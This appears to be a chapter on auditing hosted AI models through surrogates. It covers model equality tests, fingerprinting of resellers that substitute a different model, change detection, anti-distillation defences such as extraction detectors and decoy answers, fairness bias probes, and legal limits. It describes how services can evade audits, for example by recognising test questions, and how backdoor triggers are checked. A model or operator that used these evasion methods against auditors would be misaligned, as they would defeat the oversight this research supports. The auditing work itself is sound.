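Several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment with a similar problem, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. An auditor who thinks they have found a trigger mechanism in a model's weights should therefore apply the same method to a random network and, if possible,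 to a version of the model without the suspected fault. The stronger test is to use the explanation to predict an input that sets off the behaviour, then run the model on it.

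## Substituted, updated and copy-protected models

A Super Nintendo's picture chip works today as it did in 1990, so emulator developers could study it for fifteen years. A company that hosts an AI model can change it overnight without changing its name. Before relying on a surrogate, an auditor needs to know that the recorded answers came from the advertised model and that the model is still in service. Z80 enthusiasts tell clones of the processor apart by their unusual flags, but a language model rarely gives the same long answer twice, so auditors have to compare whole sets of answers.

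### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for comparing a service with a trusted reference. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from one probability distribution. The reference can be the published weights if the model is open. For a closed model, it can be the developer's own interface or answers the auditor saved earlier.

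Counting identical answers is of little use, because long answers almost never match word for word. Gao and colleagues instead take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. They average this count over many pairs and calculate

D = (average within the reference set) + (average within the tested set) − 2 × (average between the sets).

D estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers from the same set, and D should be close to 0.

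Suppose the answers are single letters. The reference gives A, A, A, B and the service gives A, B, B, B. Three of the six pairs within each set match, as do 6 of the 16 pairs between the sets, so

D = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

To judge whether 0.25 is large, the auditor mixes the eight answers and recalculates D for every way of dividing them into two sets of four. Of the 70 possible divisions, 34 give at least 0.25, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large almost half the time. With 40 answers in each set and the same proportions, fewer than one random division in 10,000 would do so.

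The researchers tried the test on open models they had altered, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Some of the altered models added a hidden watermark to their text. Others used quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, but it was much weaker at detecting the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except within the Llama family, where it detected some swaps only about 75% of the time.

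In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

### What randomness hides

A model's answers vary partly by design, because a setting called temperature controls how often the model chooses a token other than the most likely one. An auditor can set it to zero, but then the test compares only the models' top choices and misses the alternatives that ordinary users would see. Answers can also vary unintentionally, depending on which other requests the server is handling and which hardware it uses. A single mismatch therefore does not prove that the models differ, even at temperature zero.

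Randomness also makes partial substitution hard to detect. If a company sends a randomly chosen share r of requests to a cheaper model, the expected value of D is r² times its value for a complete swap, so replacing 10% of the answers produces 1% of that value.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test much weaker on smaller models. The test's detection rate for quantized versions stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. Different serving software could also produce large distances between copies of the same model. An auditor should measure how often the test catches known changes to the model being audited before treating a pass as reassuring.

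An auditor who can run the reference model can also use a rank-based test. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the reference model, then ranks the service's token within the reference model's probabilities. If the models match, the ranks should be spread evenly.

### Resellers that serve a different model

Many people reach commercial models through resellers, also called relays, which pass requests on to a developer's service or claim to. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, identify the model behind a relay by how often it picks each option when the choice is arbitrary. Their program asks the model five questions, 50 times each, and each question offers a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. The program then compares the frequencies with those in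 1,000 earlier answers per question from a trusted source.

The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in all 240 combinations of advertised and substituted model. The test clearly distinguished the two models in nearly every combination, including models from the same family. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and more than 99.5% of decisions were correct.

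The same frequencies can show how much traffic a relay diverts. Suppose the advertised model picks 7 in 60% of its answers, the substitute does so in 20%, and the relay's answers contain 50%. The substituted share is then

(60 − 50) / (60 − 20) = 25%.

In simulations with an even mixture of two models, the typical error of such estimates was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. The simulated relay chose at random which model answered each request, but a real one might recognise the test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

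A failed test does not prove substitution either. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its settings in 26 ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt (a standing instruction to the model). DeepSeek Flash almost never passed after moderate changes, such as a request for lower-case answers. The test shows whether a service behaves like the reference under the requested settings. If it doesn't, the auditor usually has to ask the operator why.

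Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Real Money, Fake Models* that unofficial resellers had supplied model access for 187 research papers. They examined 24 model offerings from three of these resellers. The answers from 11 offerings matched a different model from the one advertised. The answers from three more matched the advertised model but were unusually far from those of the official version.

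Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why an identity check is not enough. The fingerprinting method identified the correct model at all three resellers, but accuracy on medical questions was about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google's own interface. A surrogate trained on the resellers' answers would have learned mistakes that Google's service did not make. An auditor who has to use a reseller should also compare its answers with those from the official service on the task being audited.

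Zhang and colleagues also tried model equality testing on six services they set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest. The test wrongly flagged the honest services 4.7% of the time and missed substitutions 18.7% of the time.

### When to rebuild a surrogate

Even an official service can change without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers. They requested one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Log-probabilities vary from request to request, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests. In controlled tests, this method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

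The study found 37 suspected changes over more than four months, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a service would have a 35% chance of changing within six months. But rates varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per service per year, while OpenAI's 19 services had none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. No provider confirmed the details, although Nebius replied that it made changes regularly.

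Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the answers. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. Suppose their scores are 5.000 and 4.999, and an update raises the second to 5.049. The table shows how often the model chooses the first token, ignoring all others:

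| Temperature | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 0.7% |

Detecting the change would take thousands of answers at a temperature of 1, but only a few at 0.01. To find suitable prompts, the program sends each random input three times at the lowest temperature and keeps the inputs that produce different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. Similarly, an emulator tester searches for the clock cycle on which a flag changes, where a tiny difference alters the result.

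These detectors are so sensitive that an alarm does not always mean the surrogate is out of date. The auditor can check by testing the old surrogate on new queries. Suppose it agreed with the original on 95% of 1,000 queries before the alarm and on 90% of 1,000 similar ones afterwards. That fall is about four times its standard error, so the auditor should collect new answers and retrain. If agreement has not fallen, the surrogate may still be usable for ordinary inputs. The auditor should still replay every reported fault on the current system, because an update that repairs one rare fault may barely affect average agreement.

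If the model changes while the auditor is still collecting answers, it can do more damage, because the surrogate then learns a mixture of two models. Running a lightweight change detector throughout the collection lets the auditor separate the answers by version. Once the provider withdraws the old version, the answers collected from it may be the only evidence of how it behaved.

### Defences against distillation

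Providers also try to stop competitors from copying their models. These defences may affect auditors, because the queries needed to build a useful audit surrogate can look much like a competitor's.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, again use MMD, but this time the provider runs the test to look for unusual groups of queries. A program converts each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares a window of 1,500 queries with past traffic. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of windows of normal traffic. When 5% of the queries came from an extraction attempt, it flagged 59% of windows, and at 10% it flagged 94%.

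Detection alone does not change the answers or reduce a surrogate's fidelity, but the provider's response can harm the audit. If the provider closes the account halfway through, the surrogate has no data on the remaining topics. Audits may also trigger false alarms more often than the published rate, because the experiments used ordinary chats and standard test questions as normal traffic. An audit that sends thousands of systematically varied applications may look much more like extraction.

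Other defences alter the answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that distort the returned probabilities or deliberately give wrong predictions for inputs unlike those the model normally receives. The wrong predictions are especially bad for audits, since auditors often need unusual inputs. Their surrogate would learn faults that the provider had added for suspected copiers, and its measured fidelity could still be high. Resending the same inputs through the same account would seem to confirm the faults.

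Diao and colleagues propose a defence that leaves each account's answers statistically unchanged but links the random choices behind different accounts' answers. In its simplest form, for a model that takes no prompt, every account receives the same sequence of answers. Fifty accounts that each collect 100 answers then yield 100 different answers instead of 5,000. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of independent answers, so it is about seven times larger than the auditor would expect (√50 ≈ 7.1). The full version links only answers to similar questions. In experiments on images, mathematics and code, models trained on the pooled answers performed worse.

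An auditor with one account would notice no difference, but records pooled from many customers would contain less information than the same number of independent records. An auditor who treated the pooled records as independent would report too narrow a margin of error.

The third kind of defence uses decoy knowledge. In *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026), the provider gives each query a suspicion score, which rises with long questions and sustained use. When the score passes a threshold, the system adds a sentence to its answer that mentions an obsolete or irrelevant topic, such as the ancient theory of bodily humours. A copying program that chooses its next question from the last answer may follow the hint, and each decoy answer leads to three more decoys. The decoy facts are true, but they use up the query budget without adding anything useful to the surrogate.

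In tests on medicine, finance and law, this lowered the surrogates' agreement with the original, GPT-4.1, by an average of 6.2%. Dai and Dong used standard test questions to represent legitimate users and report no loss of accuracy for them. If the system misclassified an auditor as a copier, the auditor would get a less faithful surrogate in the areas that matter. The surrogate might also learn to mention bodily humours in medical answers, which most of the original's users would never see.

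An auditor working with the provider's consent can avoid these problems by asking the provider to switch off such defences for the audit, or at least to disclose them. Without consent, the auditor should report that the answers may have been altered.

### Fairness audits that reveal less of the model

Ajarra and Basu, whose September 2026 work on fairness audits opposes reconstructing the model, propose a different interface. The auditor submits one person from each group, and the provider returns only the difference between the two decisions. They call the function that describes these differences a bias probe. For 100 random pairs of a man and a woman applying for loans, the results might be:

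| Answer | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | The man gets a loan and the woman doesn't | 30 |
| 0 | Both get the same decision | 60 |
| −1 | The woman gets a loan and the man doesn't | 10 |

The average is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2, so men's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher. The auditor does not learn the rates themselves, which could be 30% and 10% if everyone in the middle row was refused, or 90% and 70% if everyone in it was approved. The auditor can pair people up in any way, provided that each group's sample is representative, because the average depends only on the two approval rates.

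The method saves queries by keeping a list of possible bias probes and querying only the pairs on which the probes give different results. In a test on the COMPAS data, it showed that the researchers' own model had larger racial disparities among people with several previous arrests.

Ajarra and Basu prove that choosing a small set of such queries that would identify every possible model is NP-complete. This does not guarantee protection for a particular model, since a problem that is hard in general can be easy for that model. Each answer of +1 or −1 also reveals both people's decisions, so the interface still leaks some information, though less than ordinary queries do.

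The researchers measure how much information an audit leaks by how far the model's answers narrow down the set of candidate models. If 1,000 models were possible at first and 20 still fit the answers, the auditor has learned log₂(1,000 / 20) ≈ 5.6 bits about the model's identity. In their experiments, bias probes leaked substantially less than an audit that reconstructed the model.

Another version, for dishonest providers, queries several similar pairs and takes the most common answer. When the provider tried to falsify answers with a probability of 40%, the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The method assumes that similar pairs usually get the same result and that the provider falsifies fewer than half of its answers.

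All these experiments used small tables of personal data and simple classifiers. A provider would also have to build the interface, and an auditor using it could not check why a particular person was refused. Bias probes suit a regulator who needs to measure a specified gap, but they cannot replace a surrogate in a search for unknown faults.

### Permission to build a surrogate

The main legal obstacle to an audit surrogate is usually the provider's contract. The 2025 terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. A surrogate that an auditor uses only to look for faults does not obviously compete with the original, but the terms did not exempt it. All three providers' terms also restricted reverse engineering, and Google's terms for its Gemini interface prohibited attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models.

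Providers have commercial reasons to enforce such rules. Diao and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that large distillation campaigns used many accounts to copy its models' reasoning, coding and tool use. A provider that sees only the queries may find it hard to tell such a campaign from an audit.

Legal protection for good-faith researchers is limited. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. Companies can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract, and a fairness audit may not count as security research. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research into bias and other harms in AI systems, partly because the obstacles came from the companies' own rules. Outside evaluators who work with developers can negotiate permission, but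 developers often still restrict them to queries, as Charnock and colleagues found in 2026.

Emulator developers have more legal precedent on their side. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a US appeals court ruled that a company could copy and disassemble the code in Sega's cartridges to learn how to make compatible games. This was fair use, an exception to copyright, because the company had a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the unprotected functional parts. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the same court allowed a company to copy the PlayStation's built-in software while developing an emulator. The finished emulator contained none of Sony's code.

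Those decisions concerned copyright in code and products that had to be compatible, so they do not settle whether an auditor may train a surrogate on an AI system's outputs. An auditor who queries a hosted model never copies its code, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights the companies have in the outputs, so a dispute would more likely be about the contract. Fair use does not automatically override a contract. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), programmers had built a free substitute for Blizzard's online gaming service, and another appeals court held them to a licence that prohibited reverse engineering. A provider can also end an auditor's access at any time, whereas Accolade and Connectix could keep studying the consoles they had bought. Until a court or legislature addresses the question directly, an auditor's safest course is to get written permission for both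 the queries and the training of a surrogate.
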